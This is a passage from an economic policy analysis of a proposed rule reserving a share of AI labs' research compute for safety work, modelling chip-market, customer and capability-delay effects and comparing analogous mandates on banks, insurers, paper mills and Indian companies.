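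This loss is small next to the growth of the market. If the supply of compute doubles in two years, as TSMC plans for its packaging capacity, it grows by about 3 percent a month, so other buyers would fall a little over a month behind. AI developers that the floor doesn't cover would be among those buyers and would have slightly less compute for capability research. Universities and safety nonprofits that rent compute would pay more too.

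The extra $7.30 goes to companies that own or make chips. SpaceX and other owners of existing capacity could charge more for the same chips as soon as they signed new contracts, but they would gain nothing from compute they had already sold years ahead at a fixed price. A lab that had locked in such a price would pay more only for the compute it added. Chip makers already profit from the shortage. TSMC's profit in the third quarter of 2026 rose 68.7 percent from a year earlier, while its revenue rose 50.9 percent.

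Once suppliers make more AI chips in response to the floor, buyers of other electronics also bear part of the cost. The effect would probably be modest. If AI uses half of the world's memory and research at the covered labs uses 30 percent of that half, even meeting the floor entirely with extra chips would take less than 4 percent of all memory. But this would add to a severe memory shortage. IDC expects phone makers to sell about 180 million phones for under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

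All of these effects reverse if ε is above 1 and the labs want less compute in total. If ε is 2 and the other numbers stay as in the worked example, compute becomes about 7 percent cheaper, other buyers get about 3.5 percent more of it, and chip owners lose income. The covered labs cut their capability compute from 94 units to about 69.

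## Whether customers or capability research give up the compute

A lab that can't get more chips can still meet a safety floor on research compute without cutting capability research, because it can move chips from serving customers to safety research. In the example with 100 units, the lab needs 25.3 more units of safety compute to keep its 94 units of capability compute. It could free them by raising prices, tightening the usage limits on subscriptions or closing its free service. Only a separate minimum for customer compute, like the one in the AI Futures Project's plan, would rule this out.

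Labs may not be able to take that much compute from customers, though. At Anthropic, 25.3 units would be roughly two thirds of what paying customers used in the first half of 2026. If the compute comes from capability research instead, the loss would be a little over a month of progress in a year and a half, by a rough calculation.

### How labs split their compute

The most recent figures come from Anthropic's S-1, from which Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went mostly to research and model development, but it also includes free users and any other use by Anthropic's staff.

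Two other figures are consistent with the 27 percent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense and revenue of $16.286 billion for the same six months. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, takes an 85 percent margin from the filing. If this is the gross margin, serving customers cost 15 percent of revenue, or $2.4 billion, which is 27 percent of the compute expense. This is an upper limit on customers' share of that expense because the cost of serving them includes more than compute.

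For 2025, Epoch AI used press reports to get nearly the same split as Gan. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training its models and $2.7 billion on running them for customers, which puts R&D at 60 percent of the two combined.

OpenAI's figures are less certain. Epoch AI's estimates put R&D at about three quarters of the company's compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI starts from reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. Training and research make up only 69 percent of that total, but OpenAI spreads the cost of its research compute over several years, so it probably spent more than $1 billion on it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts all R&D compute at about $5 billion, which raises the share to 74 percent.

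According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. The inference half serves around a billion users, so it includes non-paying users, unlike Gan's figure for Anthropic, which covers only paying customers.

Both estimates of R&D's share of OpenAI's compute spending may be too high. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* cites documents that put inference spending at $3.76 billion in 2024, twice the amount Epoch AI uses. With $5 billion of R&D compute, R&D's share would be 57 percent. The same documents show $8.67 billion of inference spending in the first nine months of 2025. If that rate continued through December and OpenAI spent the $9 billion on R&D compute that Epoch AI projected, R&D's share in 2025 was about 44 percent.

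These figures are all shares of spending, except for the even split in 2025, and a dollar doesn't always buy the same number of chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. This was half of its compute expense for the quarter, based on the total in Sacra's *Anthropic*.

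### What customers would lose

If the lab took all 25.3 units from customers, they would lose the share of their compute shown in the table. All compute that doesn't go to customers is counted as research, and safety is assumed to start with 6 percent of that.

| Split | Customers' share of compute | Customer compute per 100 units of research | Cut for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50% | 100 | 25% |
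| Gan's baseline | 45% | 82 | 31% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 38% | 61 | 41% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 27% | 37 | 68% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 25% | 33 | 76% |

Free users' compute could change the Anthropic rows a lot. If they used 10 percent of all compute in the first half of 2026, research would have had 63 percent instead of 73, so the floor would require less extra safety compute. Paying and free users together would then lose 43 percent of their compute.

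Some customer compute may be impossible to move to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models on their own cloud services. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a developer may not control the chips that run its models there, so it may be unable to reassign them.

The cost to the lab depends on whether it can raise prices. In the first half of 2026, each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue. Serving them 68 percent less at the same prices would have freed compute that cost $1.7 billion, but lost about $11 billion in revenue. If demand elasticity were 1.11, as Demirer and colleagues estimate for a single host, Anthropic could have made the same cut, charged 2.8 times as much per unit, and lost only 11 percent of its revenue, or $1.8 billion. Nobody has observed price changes that large, so this result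 is only indicative.

If every lab had to meet the floor and they all served customers less, customers would have fewer alternatives. Prices might then rise enough to increase the labs' revenue, as a poor harvest can raise farmers' total income.

Even in the favourable case, Anthropic would save nothing by taking compute from customers instead of buying another $1.7 billion worth. A lab would mainly take compute from customers when it can't get chips at a reasonable price. When Anthropic needed more compute in the third quarter, it paid the short-notice premium. Rijo gives that premium as one of the two main reasons an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million.

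### Gan's comparison of the two sources

Gan asks which source of extra safety compute a regulator should prefer. Gan models one lab during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk that humans lose control of AI. Gan takes both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The lab starts with the baseline split of 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers.

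The regulator tries to minimize the risk while limiting how much customers may lose. In the main case, they may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise get during the takeoff period, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

If customers give up the compute, every capability arrives on its original date. With constant shares, the lab can raise safety from 5 to 14.8 percent of all compute before customers reach the limit on their losses, which leaves them with 35.2 percent. Safety then has 23 percent of research compute, close to the floor in the example, and the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent.

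Taking the compute from capability research slows progress. Safety researchers get more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but the lab also spends more months exposed to the dangers of its existing models. In the baseline, the extra time matters more, so a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces risk 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from customers would reduce risk more.

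But slower research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when the lab no longer needs compute for capability research and can use it to serve them. Gan calls the benefit of reaching that point the value of finishing. It depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use.

Customers and capability research are equally good sources of compute if customers can use 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the takeoff period. Above that threshold, the compute should come from customers. If they can use all of the freed compute, their share jumps to 95 percent when the period ends, and taking compute from capability research would be expensive because it delays that jump. Below the threshold, some of the compute should come from capability research too. If customers can't use any of the freed compute, their share stays at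 45 percent, and the best constant split takes 9.3 percentage points from capability research and none from customers. This split delays the end of the period by 1.2 months and lowers the risk to 55 percent.

### What reverses the answer

The 63.5 percent figure depends on Gan's assumptions. Gan varies them one at a time and finds that several determine whether customers or capability research give up the compute, regardless of how much freed compute customers can use.

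| Assumption | Baseline | Capability research should also pay | Customers should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research's share of compute | 50% | above 64% | below 42% |
| Pace elasticity β | 0.5 | below 0.31 | above 0.85 |
| Value of services grows with compute to the power | 0.5 | at 0.25 | at 0.75 |

The pace elasticity, β, is the percentage by which capability progress speeds up when capability compute rises by one percent. Taking one percentage point of compute from capability research delays progress less when β is low or when research starts with a large share, which strengthens the case for taking the compute from research rather than from customers.

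The last row concerns how quickly customers' losses grow as they lose compute. With a low power, the first units lost matter little but later ones matter a great deal, which favours sparing customers. Gan notes that token-demand estimates such as the 1.11 imply a power of only about 0.1, which would strongly favour taking compute from research.

The size of the floor matters for the same reason. If all of the floor's compute comes from customers, each further unit taken hurts them more than the last. Once they are down to 22 percent of compute, taking the next unit from research does less harm, even if customers can use everything after the takeoff period. At Gan's baseline, customers reach that share when the floor is about 36 percent of research compute, so floors of a quarter or a third are below the threshold. The length of the takeoff period and the level of risk at full speed hardly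 affect the threshold.

On Anthropic's 2026 accounts, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research, because research's 73 percent share of compute is above the limit of 64. But if 6 percent of research compute goes to safety, capability research has only about 69 percent of the total. If free users and other internal uses take another 5 percent of all compute, its share falls to 64. On the 2025 accounts, Anthropic was just below the limit, and OpenAI was well below it if half of its compute went to research. The same rule could therefore favour different sources at two competing labs.

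The baseline answer also depends on what a lab would do with half of its compute after AI has overtaken the best human experts. Anthropic's filing supports both extremes. The company describes a single pool of compute that can move between uses, but it also warns that it could end up with infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs.

In Gan's model, a floor that starts high and then falls works better than a constant one. Knowledge gained early protects against all later dangers, and customers lose less while models are still weak and compute is scarce. For the same loss to customers, starting with more than a third of all compute in safety and then reducing the share lowers the risk to 51 percent, compared with 58 percent under a constant floor. Proposals such as ptd's instead start low and raise the floor as models improve. They would make sense if safety research became at least three times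 as productive over the period as models improved.

### What a lab would choose by itself

Gan's results are recommendations to a regulator. The lab in the model has no interests of its own and carries out whatever split it receives. The model also takes installed compute as given. Gan says that a model of how regulation changes the demand for compute would have to include investment, construction times, customer revenue and a private compliance objective, meaning the lab's own reasons for choosing one way of complying over another.

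The demand elasticity ε from the earlier calculations can represent those reasons. A lab with a fixed stock of chips shifts them between uses until the last unit of compute is worth the same in each. Under the floor, each unit of capability compute requires another third of a unit for safety, so it has to be worth as much as 1.33 units of customer compute. The table assumes that the last unit of customer compute becomes about 1 percent more valuable to the lab for each 1 percent of compute that customers lose.

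| Demand elasticity ε | Capability compute, Anthropic's 2026 split | Taken from customers | Capability compute, Gan's baseline split | Taken from customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 25.3 | 94 | 25.3 |
| 0.25 | 82.3 | 9.7 | 85.0 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 78.5 | 4.7 | 80.3 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 2 | 72.3 | −3.7 | 70.0 | −6.7 |

With ε = 0.5, most of the compute given up comes from capability research, which loses about three times as much as customers do under Anthropic's split. With ε = 1, as in a race for a fixed prize, customers lose none. With ε above 1, customers gain compute, because the floor makes capability research so expensive that the lab moves some compute from research to customers.

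Customers would give up more compute if the lab kept its prices the same. With demand above its capacity, Anthropic could for a while turn customers away and still sell the rest of its compute at the same price. Each unit it took from customers would then be worth the same to the lab. With ε = 0.5, the lab would keep 84 units of capability compute and take 12 from customers, as if it could buy chips at a constant price.

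The effects from the chip market already include these effects. The calculation for all large labs, in which their research used 30 percent of the world's compute, included the labs' own customers among the other buyers who might give up chips.

Anthropic seems to value research highly. Gan quotes the company calling itself "first and foremost a research lab" and infers that it values a unit of research compute above the revenue that unit would bring in from customers. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI can take over improving AI. But the current split of compute between research and customers already reflects how highly Anthropic values research. ε depends on how much more valuable the last unit of research compute becomes when the lab has to cut back. A lab that expects to lose everything if it falls slightly behind has an ε near zero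 and would take the compute from its customers. Gan recommends the reverse for a lab with Anthropic's 2026 accounts.

Anthropic also needs its customers' money. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $80 billion a year and the payments due under its compute contracts at $69.8 billion for the 12 months from October 2026. Anthropic has about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a large loss of revenue for a year or so, but it would then have less to spend on new compute. It would therefore probably take only part of the 25.3 units from customers.

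### From lost compute to lost months

Gan's model includes an equation for the speed of capability progress, which can turn lost compute into lost time. Let F stand for capability, running from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and K for capability compute. Then

speed of progress = q(F) × K^β

where q(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F. Better models speed up research, so q rises as F does. Gan sets β to 0.5 (the paper's own symbol for it is ε), so a lab with half the capability compute progresses at 71 percent of the speed.

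We can treat K^β as the research effort that the lab adds each month. Getting from F = 0 to F = 1 takes the same total effort with or without the floor, because the lab passes through the same levels of capability with equally productive models. The delay is the extra time the lab needs to accumulate that effort with the floor in place.

Gan assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months. With β = 0.5, monthly effort then doubles every 12 months. Suppose the floor leaves the lab with a fraction r of the capability compute it would otherwise have. If it would have finished in 18 months without the floor, it now finishes after T months, where

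2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) / r^0.5

Under a fixed budget, r is 75/94, or 0.80, and r^0.5 is 0.893. The right-hand side is 1 + 1.83/0.893, or 3.05, and T is 19.3 months. The floor delays the end of the period by 1.3 months.

| How the lab meets the floor | Capability compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Customers give up 25.3 units | 94 | none |
| ε = 0.5, chips at a constant price | 84.0 | 0.6 months |
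| ε = 0.5, fixed chips, some taken from customers (Anthropic's 2026 split) | 78.5 | 1.0 months |
| Fixed research budget | 75 | 1.3 months |
| ε = 2, chips at a constant price | 59.8 | 2.6 months |

A 20 percent cut delays a lab so little because compute is growing so fast. A lab with 20 percent less capability compute has what it would have had about two months earlier. Under a fixed budget, it can therefore never fall more than two months behind, whatever the value of β and however long the takeoff period lasts. The delay grows gradually. The lab is 0.8 months late for a capability it would have reached in month 9, and 1.3 months late by the end of the period. If the period took 36 months at full speed, the lab would finish 1.7 months late.

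The delay under a fixed budget changes with β and with the growth of compute as follows.

| Pace elasticity β | Compute doubles every 6 months | Every 12 months | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 months | 1.1 months | 1.3 months |
| 0.5 | 1.3 months | 1.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 0.8 | 1.6 months | 2.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 1 | 1.7 months | 2.6 months | 4.6 months |

Recent growth has been near the fast end of the range. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose fourfold in a year, from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion, though Gan calls this a fast case. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025 together. Both rates amount to doubling roughly every six months. If the shortage of memory and advanced wafers slowed this growth, the same floor would cause a longer delay. There is less evidence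 for β, which Gan assumes rather than estimates.

The estimate of zero delay when customers give up the compute is too optimistic if lower revenue leads the lab to order less compute. Suppose the lost revenue stretched the doubling time for compute from 6 months to 6.5. The lab would finish half a month late even though the floor took nothing directly from capability research. At a doubling time of about 7¼ months, the delay would be the same as under a fixed budget. Gan's model leaves out this effect because it takes the growth of compute as given.

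Safety work that also advances capability has the opposite effect. If a fifth of safety compute in effect counts as capability compute, as the AI Futures Project assumed, the delay under a fixed budget falls from 1.3 months to 1.0. If customers gave up all the compute for the floor, the lab would finish about 0.3 months earlier than with no floor. Gan finds that a regulator who must set the shares in advance loses more from not knowing whether safety work has this side effect than from not knowing how productive the work is. In the main case with full use of freed compute, the side effect can leave the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed regulator could achieve.

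## What firms did under other rules that fix a share or force an outlay

Nobody has yet imposed a safety floor on an AI lab, but governments have imposed similar rules on banks, health insurers, paper mills and large Indian companies. Some of these rules set a minimum share, and others forced firms to spend money they would rather have spent elsewhere. A firm could comply by expanding the part the rule protected, shrinking the rest of its business, or both.

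Firms seldom raised their total budgets in response to these rules, and banks shrank. Insurers and paper mills kept their totals roughly constant, so the required spending displaced other spending almost one for one, as it would at a lab with a capability burden of 1. How far these results apply to AI labs depends on why each group of firms responded as it did.

### European banks and the 9 percent ratio

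A bank's capital ratio is its equity, roughly the money shareholders have invested plus the profits the bank has kept, divided by its assets, with risky assets counted more heavily than safe ones. In late 2011, during the euro debt crisis, the European Banking Authority (EBA) told a group of large banks to reach a ratio of 9 percent by mid-2012. A bank with 7 units of equity and 100 of assets could comply by raising 2 more units from shareholders or by cutting its assets to about 78.

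Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2019), in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, compared banks in the EBA exercise with similar banks outside it. This was possible because the EBA chose banks by their size within their own country, so a bank of a given size could be included in one country and excluded in another. The banks in the exercise raised their capital ratios by cutting their risk-weighted assets rather than by raising more equity.

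According to *Higher capital requirements*, a summary by IWH, the German research institute where Gropp works, these banks' ratios rose by 1.9 percentage points more than the comparison group's, and their lending shrank by 16 percentage points. These figures are consistent, since a bank with a ratio of 10 percent that cut all its assets by 16 percent would reach 11.9 percent without any new equity. Companies that depended on these banks for large loans grew 5 percentage points less, and their investment grew 6 points less.

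Gropp and colleagues consider the results consistent with debt overhang. If a bank might not be able to repay its debts, part of the value of new equity goes to its creditors, because they become more likely to be repaid. Shareholders may then prefer shrinking the bank to putting in more money.

The main weakness of this evidence is its timing. Bank shares were cheap in 2011 and the deadline was only months away, so banks might raise more equity under a rule introduced in calmer times. The comparison may also overstate the total fall in lending, since some borrowers probably moved to banks outside the exercise.

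A second study of the same exercise, *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* by Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, found a different response. Before regulators calculate the ratio, they adjust a bank's equity, for example by deducting assets that would be worth little if the bank failed. The study found that banks substantially increased their regulatory capital by reducing these adjustments, without a matching increase in the equity on their books. The banks therefore raised the required capital largely by changing how it was counted, much as a lab might relabel capability work as safety work.

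### Health insurers and the 80 percent rule

Since 2011, US health insurers have had to spend at least 80 percent of their premiums on medical claims in the markets for individuals and small employers, and 85 percent in the market for large employers. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. The rule was supposed to lower premiums. Affected insurers in the individual market had been spending an average of 71 percent of premiums on claims. For every $100 of premiums, such an insurer could comply by cutting the premium to $89 or letting claims rise from $71 to $80.

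Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, used insurers' filings from 2005 to 2013 to see which they did. They compared insurers whose earlier ratios were below the minimum with insurers that already complied, and allowed for the two groups' different past trends. The table shows their estimates for the individual market. The last column is an original calculation that treats premiums as the total budget, claims as the required part, and administration and profit as the remainder, which corresponds to capability compute under a floor.

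| Year | Claims as a share of premiums | Claims per customer | Premium per customer | Implied burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | +6.6 points | +4.8% | −3.6% | 1.14 |
| 2012 | +8.2 points | +9.5% | −1.0% | 1.03 |
| 2013 | +9.4 points | +11.2% | −0.8% | 1.02 |

None of these premium changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. When Cicala and colleagues accounted for how far below the minimum each insurer had been, they found that premiums fell in the first year, but the effect faded. The affected insurers ended up charging about the same premiums as before and spending a larger share of them on claims.

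The rule gave insurers little reason to keep claims down. An insurer that collects $100 and pays $79 in claims must refund $1. If claims rise to $80, it refunds nothing and is no worse off. But to keep claims at $79, it must pay for work such as bargaining with hospitals and checking bills. The affected insurers also cut their administrative spending by roughly 13 percent, though this estimate is imprecise and uses only one year of data from before the rule. They may also have offered more generous cover. The data can't distinguish this from weaker cost control, so some of the extra claims may have been worth having.

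Relabelling explains little of the rise, because the spending on quality of care that insurers could count as claims came to only about 1 percent of premiums.

A bigger problem for the study is that other parts of the same health reform took effect at almost the same time. Insurers had to cover customers' children up to age 26, for example, and pay for preventive care in full. If these changes brought sicker customers to the affected insurers, claims would have risen anyway. Cicala and colleagues calculate that even if these insurers had gained 20 percent more customers, the newcomers would have had to be 42 percent sicker than existing customers to explain a 7 percent rise in claims. That seems unlikely for a group that included many people in their early twenties.

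### Paper mills and pollution equipment

Environmental rules can force a factory to buy equipment that reduces pollution but doesn't increase production. Gray and Shadbegian (1998), in *Environmental Regulation, Investment Timing, and Technology Choice*, used US census data to study how such spending affected other investment at paper mills, mostly in the 1980s. They had annual investment figures for 116 mills and details of pollution spending for a smaller group.

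Mills that invested more in pollution equipment over the whole period invested less in production, by about $1 million for each extra $1 million of pollution investment, according to *Environmental Regulation Affects Technology Choice* (1998), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

There is little evidence for the obvious explanation, a shortage of money. When Gray and Shadbegian added cash flow to their analysis, the estimate barely changed, and cash flow had no clear relationship with investment. A shortage is still possible, because Kaplan and Zingales showed that cash flow is a poor guide to whether a firm can raise money.

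Part of the effect came from companies shifting productive investment towards mills with less strict requirements, as Gray and Shadbegian conclude. In their supplementary tables, the negative relationship is about 1.7 times as strong among mills within the same company as among all mills, which is what such a shift would produce. A company that shifted investment this way gave up less production overall than the one-for-one figure for its mills suggests.

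The study's main weakness is that regulators didn't assign pollution spending at random. An old mill might need a lot of pollution equipment and also be a poor place to expand production. Gray and Shadbegian tried to check for this by predicting each mill's pollution spending from factors such as local air quality, state enforcement and the mill's energy use in 1972. They found no sign of bias, but these factors predicted spending so poorly that the test could easily have missed it.

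Later studies of research spending, which is closer to what an AI lab does, give more mixed results. *Where Does Energy R&D Come From* used patents to test whether research on alternative energy displaced other research. It did at alternative-energy firms but not at carmakers. Across whole industries, it displaced some research, but only in industries that did energy research. Research in one field therefore seems to compete mostly with research in neighbouring fields, perhaps because both need the same specialists. The researchers' summary on VoxEU describes the displacement at energy firms as substituting clean for dirty technology.

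Hottenrott and Rexhäuser (2015), in *Policy-Induced Environmental Technology and Inventive Efforts*, studied German firms that had adopted environmental technology because of regulation. They found that it displaced some of the firms' own R&D, especially at firms that had trouble raising money. When a subsidy helped pay for the technology, it displaced no R&D. The firms' innovation results didn't suffer either way. The firms may have cut their least useful projects, or the damage may have appeared too late for the study to capture.

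### Indian companies and the 2 percent target

A 2013 Indian law requires companies above a certain size to spend at least 2 percent of their average profit over the previous three years on social programmes such as education and health, or to explain why they didn't. Before the law, most of the companies it covers spent less than that, but some spent more.

Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, looked at what both groups did. There are no reliable figures for most companies from before the law took effect, but India's securities regulator had already required the 100 largest listed companies to report their social spending. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 of them.

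| | 45 companies below 2% before the law | 10 companies at or above 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profit, year before | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Share of profit, first year | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Total spending, year before | 14.1bn rupees | 16.4bn rupees |
| Total spending, first year | 22.6bn rupees | 13.0bn rupees |

Total spending rose, but cuts by the ten high spenders offset 40 percent of the increase from the other 45. The high spenders cut about two thirds of their excess over the target.

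This could be a coincidence, because there were only ten companies and no large companies outside the law to compare them with. High spenders also often drift back towards the average without a law. But the average here was only about 1 percent, and companies that had spent between 1 and 2 percent raised their spending instead of cutting it. In the law's first year, many companies also clustered at exactly 2 percent, which they hadn't done before. Tantri (2023), in *How A Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy*, looks at a five-year period around the mandate's introduction and also concludes that it led companies to reduce their social spending.

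Dharmapala and Khanna suggest several reasons for the cuts. Before the law, a company could show that it was unusually responsible by spending 3 or 4 percent while others spent almost nothing. Once everyone spent 2 percent, it would have had to spend much more to stand out, and it might have decided that this wasn't worth the cost. Or managers may have taken the official figure as the right amount. Similarly, a 1993 US tax law that limited deductions for executive salaries to $1 million led some companies that had been paying their chief executives less to raise their salaries to that amount.

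Some Indian companies paid for the required social spending partly by cutting back elsewhere. The law reduced the share of covered companies that advertised, perhaps because social programmes and advertising both improve a company's reputation.

The stock market's reaction gives a rough estimate of v, the value a firm gets back from each dollar of required spending. When the government first announced the plan in 2010, companies just above the profit threshold lost 2.6 to 3.3 percent of their market value relative to companies just below it. Dharmapala and Khanna attribute about 1 percentage point of this to compliance and disclosure costs. The remaining 1.6 to 2.3 points are close to the 2 percent of profits that companies expected to have to spend, so investors seem to have thought that companies would get back at most a fifth of the money. If a government announced a floor for AI labs,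 researchers could make a similar estimate from the share prices of listed labs.

Spending more didn't always achieve much either. *Beyond disclosure* (2026) compared Indian companies with similar companies abroad and found that the mandate improved environmental and social ratings, but only at companies that substantially raised their spending and set up independent, expert committees to oversee it.

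### Could labs end up shrinking like the banks?

A lab can reassign chips from capability research to safety, but a bank can't turn a loan into equity. A bank that won't raise equity has to shrink until its existing equity is enough to meet the requirement. If a lab were similarly stuck with 6 units of safety compute, it would have to cut its research budget from 100 units to 24 to meet a 25 percent floor. By reassigning chips, it can meet the floor and still run 75 units of capability compute. It would go below 75 only if its demand elasticity were above 1.

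The cost of new equity still affects whether a lab does better than 75 units. In October 2026 it didn't look like a serious obstacle for Anthropic, but the company's enormous compute contracts could create something like a debt overhang if its prospects worsened. Any new money would then partly benefit its suppliers, by making them more certain of being paid, so new investors would want better terms. The bank study is therefore a better guide to how labs would meet a floor in a slump than to how they would in 2026.

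The bank study also shows the danger of a short deadline. Labs with only months to comply couldn't get many more chips, so their quickest response would also be to cut whatever the rule doesn't protect.

### Would labs let safety compute become wasteful?

No proposal caps a lab's profits, so labs don't face the rule that shaped the insurers' behaviour. The insurers' burden of about 1 also came from a market where they apparently couldn't charge customers more. Nothing similar fixes a lab's research budget over several years, so the insurer study is weak evidence that labs wouldn't expand their budgets.

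But a floor would weaken a lab's reason to economise on safety compute, just as the insurance rule weakened insurers' reasons to economise on claims. Suppose a lab with a research budget of 100 units found a way to do its 25 units of safety work with 15. It would still have to use 25 units for safety, so it couldn't move the other 10 to capability research. It could use them for more safety research, which is the purpose of the floor, or it could keep the wasteful method and avoid the effort of improving it.

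A lab would be most tempted to pad its safety work if it had run out of safety projects it wanted to do. Anthropic has said that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so part of an increase from 6 units to 25 might go to projects chosen because they use a lot of chips. Running the same test on a model a million times is an easy way to use compute. The lab's capability research would lose just as much compute as if the safety work were excellent.

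### Are labs more like energy firms or carmakers?

The energy firms, where new research displaced old, probably resemble an AI lab more than the carmakers do, because safety and capability research need the same chips and many of the same engineers. Google and Meta have large research budgets outside AI and could pay for more safety work from those, but that would help only if the money bought more chips.

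At Anthropic, a shortage of chips is more likely than a shortage of money to make safety compute displace capability research. Government subsidies for safety compute might therefore work less well than subsidies did for the German firms. If a subsidy pays for all 19 extra units of safety compute but the lab can't get any more chips, capability research still falls from 94 units to 75. The subsidy would help a small lab that can't raise money and competes for chips against larger ones, although some of the public money would go into higher chip prices.

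The paper companies favoured plants with less strict requirements when they invested, and labs could do the same. A lab under a national floor might build its next capability cluster through a foreign affiliate that the floor didn't cover. The country's own figures would then show a large fall in capability compute, even if worldwide capability research had hardly changed.

### Would labs treat the floor as a target?

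A 25 percent floor would be at least as visible a target as India's 2 percent requirement, especially if labs had to publish the share they devote to safety. Labs also have a reason to stand out from one another on safety, as the high-spending Indian companies did on social programmes.

This wouldn't matter much at first under a 25 percent floor, because all labs are far below that if the others are anything like Anthropic. It could matter under a floor that starts low, such as the roughly 5 percent in the AI Futures Project's plan. A lab that devotes 6 percent of its compute to safety would drop to about 5.3 percent if it gave up two thirds of its excess, as the Indian high spenders did. That would cut its safety compute by 11 percent and raise its capability compute by less than 1 percent.

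The effect on capability research could be much larger later on. Suppose models become so dangerous that a lab would give safety 35 percent of its research compute without any rule. If a 25 percent floor became the accepted standard and the lab moved two thirds of the way down to it, its safety share would fall to about 28 percent. With a budget of 100 units, capability compute would be about 72 units instead of 65. The floor would speed up capability research by making it acceptable for the lab to do less safety work than it would otherwise have chosen.

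## How the wording of the rule changes the result

A safety floor reserves a fixed share of a lab's compute for safety, so the compute left for capabilities grows as fast as the lab's total compute. A cap on the amount of capability compute would restrict the lab more each month.

### Four rules for one growing lab

Take the lab with a research budget of 100 units, of which 6 go to safety and 94 to capability, and let the budget double every six months. Any of these rules would cut its capability compute to 75 units on the first day:

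- A *share floor* gives safety at least 25 percent of the research budget.
- A *fixed amount* gives safety at least 25 units.
- A *share cap* limits capability research to 75 percent of the research budget.
- An *absolute cap* limits capability research to 75 units.

For each rule, the table shows capability compute if the research budget grows as planned. Gan's equation for the speed of progress gives the delay, using a takeoff period of 18 months and a pace elasticity of 0.5.

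| Rule | Start | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 188 | 376 | 752 | – |
| Share floor | 75 | 150 | 300 | 600 | 1.3 months |
| Fixed amount | 75 | 175 | 375 | 752 | 0.2 months |
| Share cap | 75 | 150 | 300 | 600 | 1.3 months |
| Absolute cap | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 17.4 months |

Under either share rule, capability compute stays 20 percent below plan, or about two months behind it, but still grows eightfold in 18 months. The lag is longer if the lab grows more slowly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. At that rate, a 20 percent cut equals about two and a half months of growth.

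The fixed amount of 25 units soon stops affecting the lab's choice. By month 12 the lab would choose 24 units of safety compute without any rule, and a few weeks later it would choose more than 25. In Gan's model, what a lab learns about safety depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount, so the lab would learn less and less from a fixed amount as its total compute grew. This may understate the value of a fixed amount for research that doesn't need the largest models.

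Most of the delay under the absolute cap comes from stopping growth rather than from the initial cut. A cap at 94 units would cut nothing on the first day but would still delay the end of the takeoff period by nearly 14 months.

### What another chip is worth

Suppose the lab can get 10 more units than it had planned. With no rule, it would use 9.4 of them for capability research. It can use 7.5 under the share floor or the share cap, all 10 under the fixed amount, and none under the absolute cap.

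The fixed amount works like a flat fee. The lab has to pay for 19 extra units of safety compute, but the next unit of capability compute then costs only p, the price of a chip, compared with 1.333p under the share floor. If the lab can finance the fee and chip prices don't change, it has no reason to cut capability research, whatever its demand elasticity ε. It would buy slightly more than 94 units of capability compute, because it no longer adds safety compute to each one. Under the share floor, it would buy 75 if ε were 1.

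This advantage shrinks if the extra demand raises chip prices. With an ε of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 1, the labs would keep about 90 units of capability compute under the fixed amount and 81 under the share floor. If they couldn't get any more chips or money, they would keep 75 under both.

The share cap, like the share floor, raises the cost of capability compute, but it lets the lab choose what other compute to buy. This matters most when the cap is a share of all the lab's compute, because the lab can then comply by serving more customers. If their payments cover the cost of the extra chips, the cap costs the lab nothing. A share cap is therefore easier to meet than a safety floor that permits the same amount of capability compute, and it may not lead to any more safety research.

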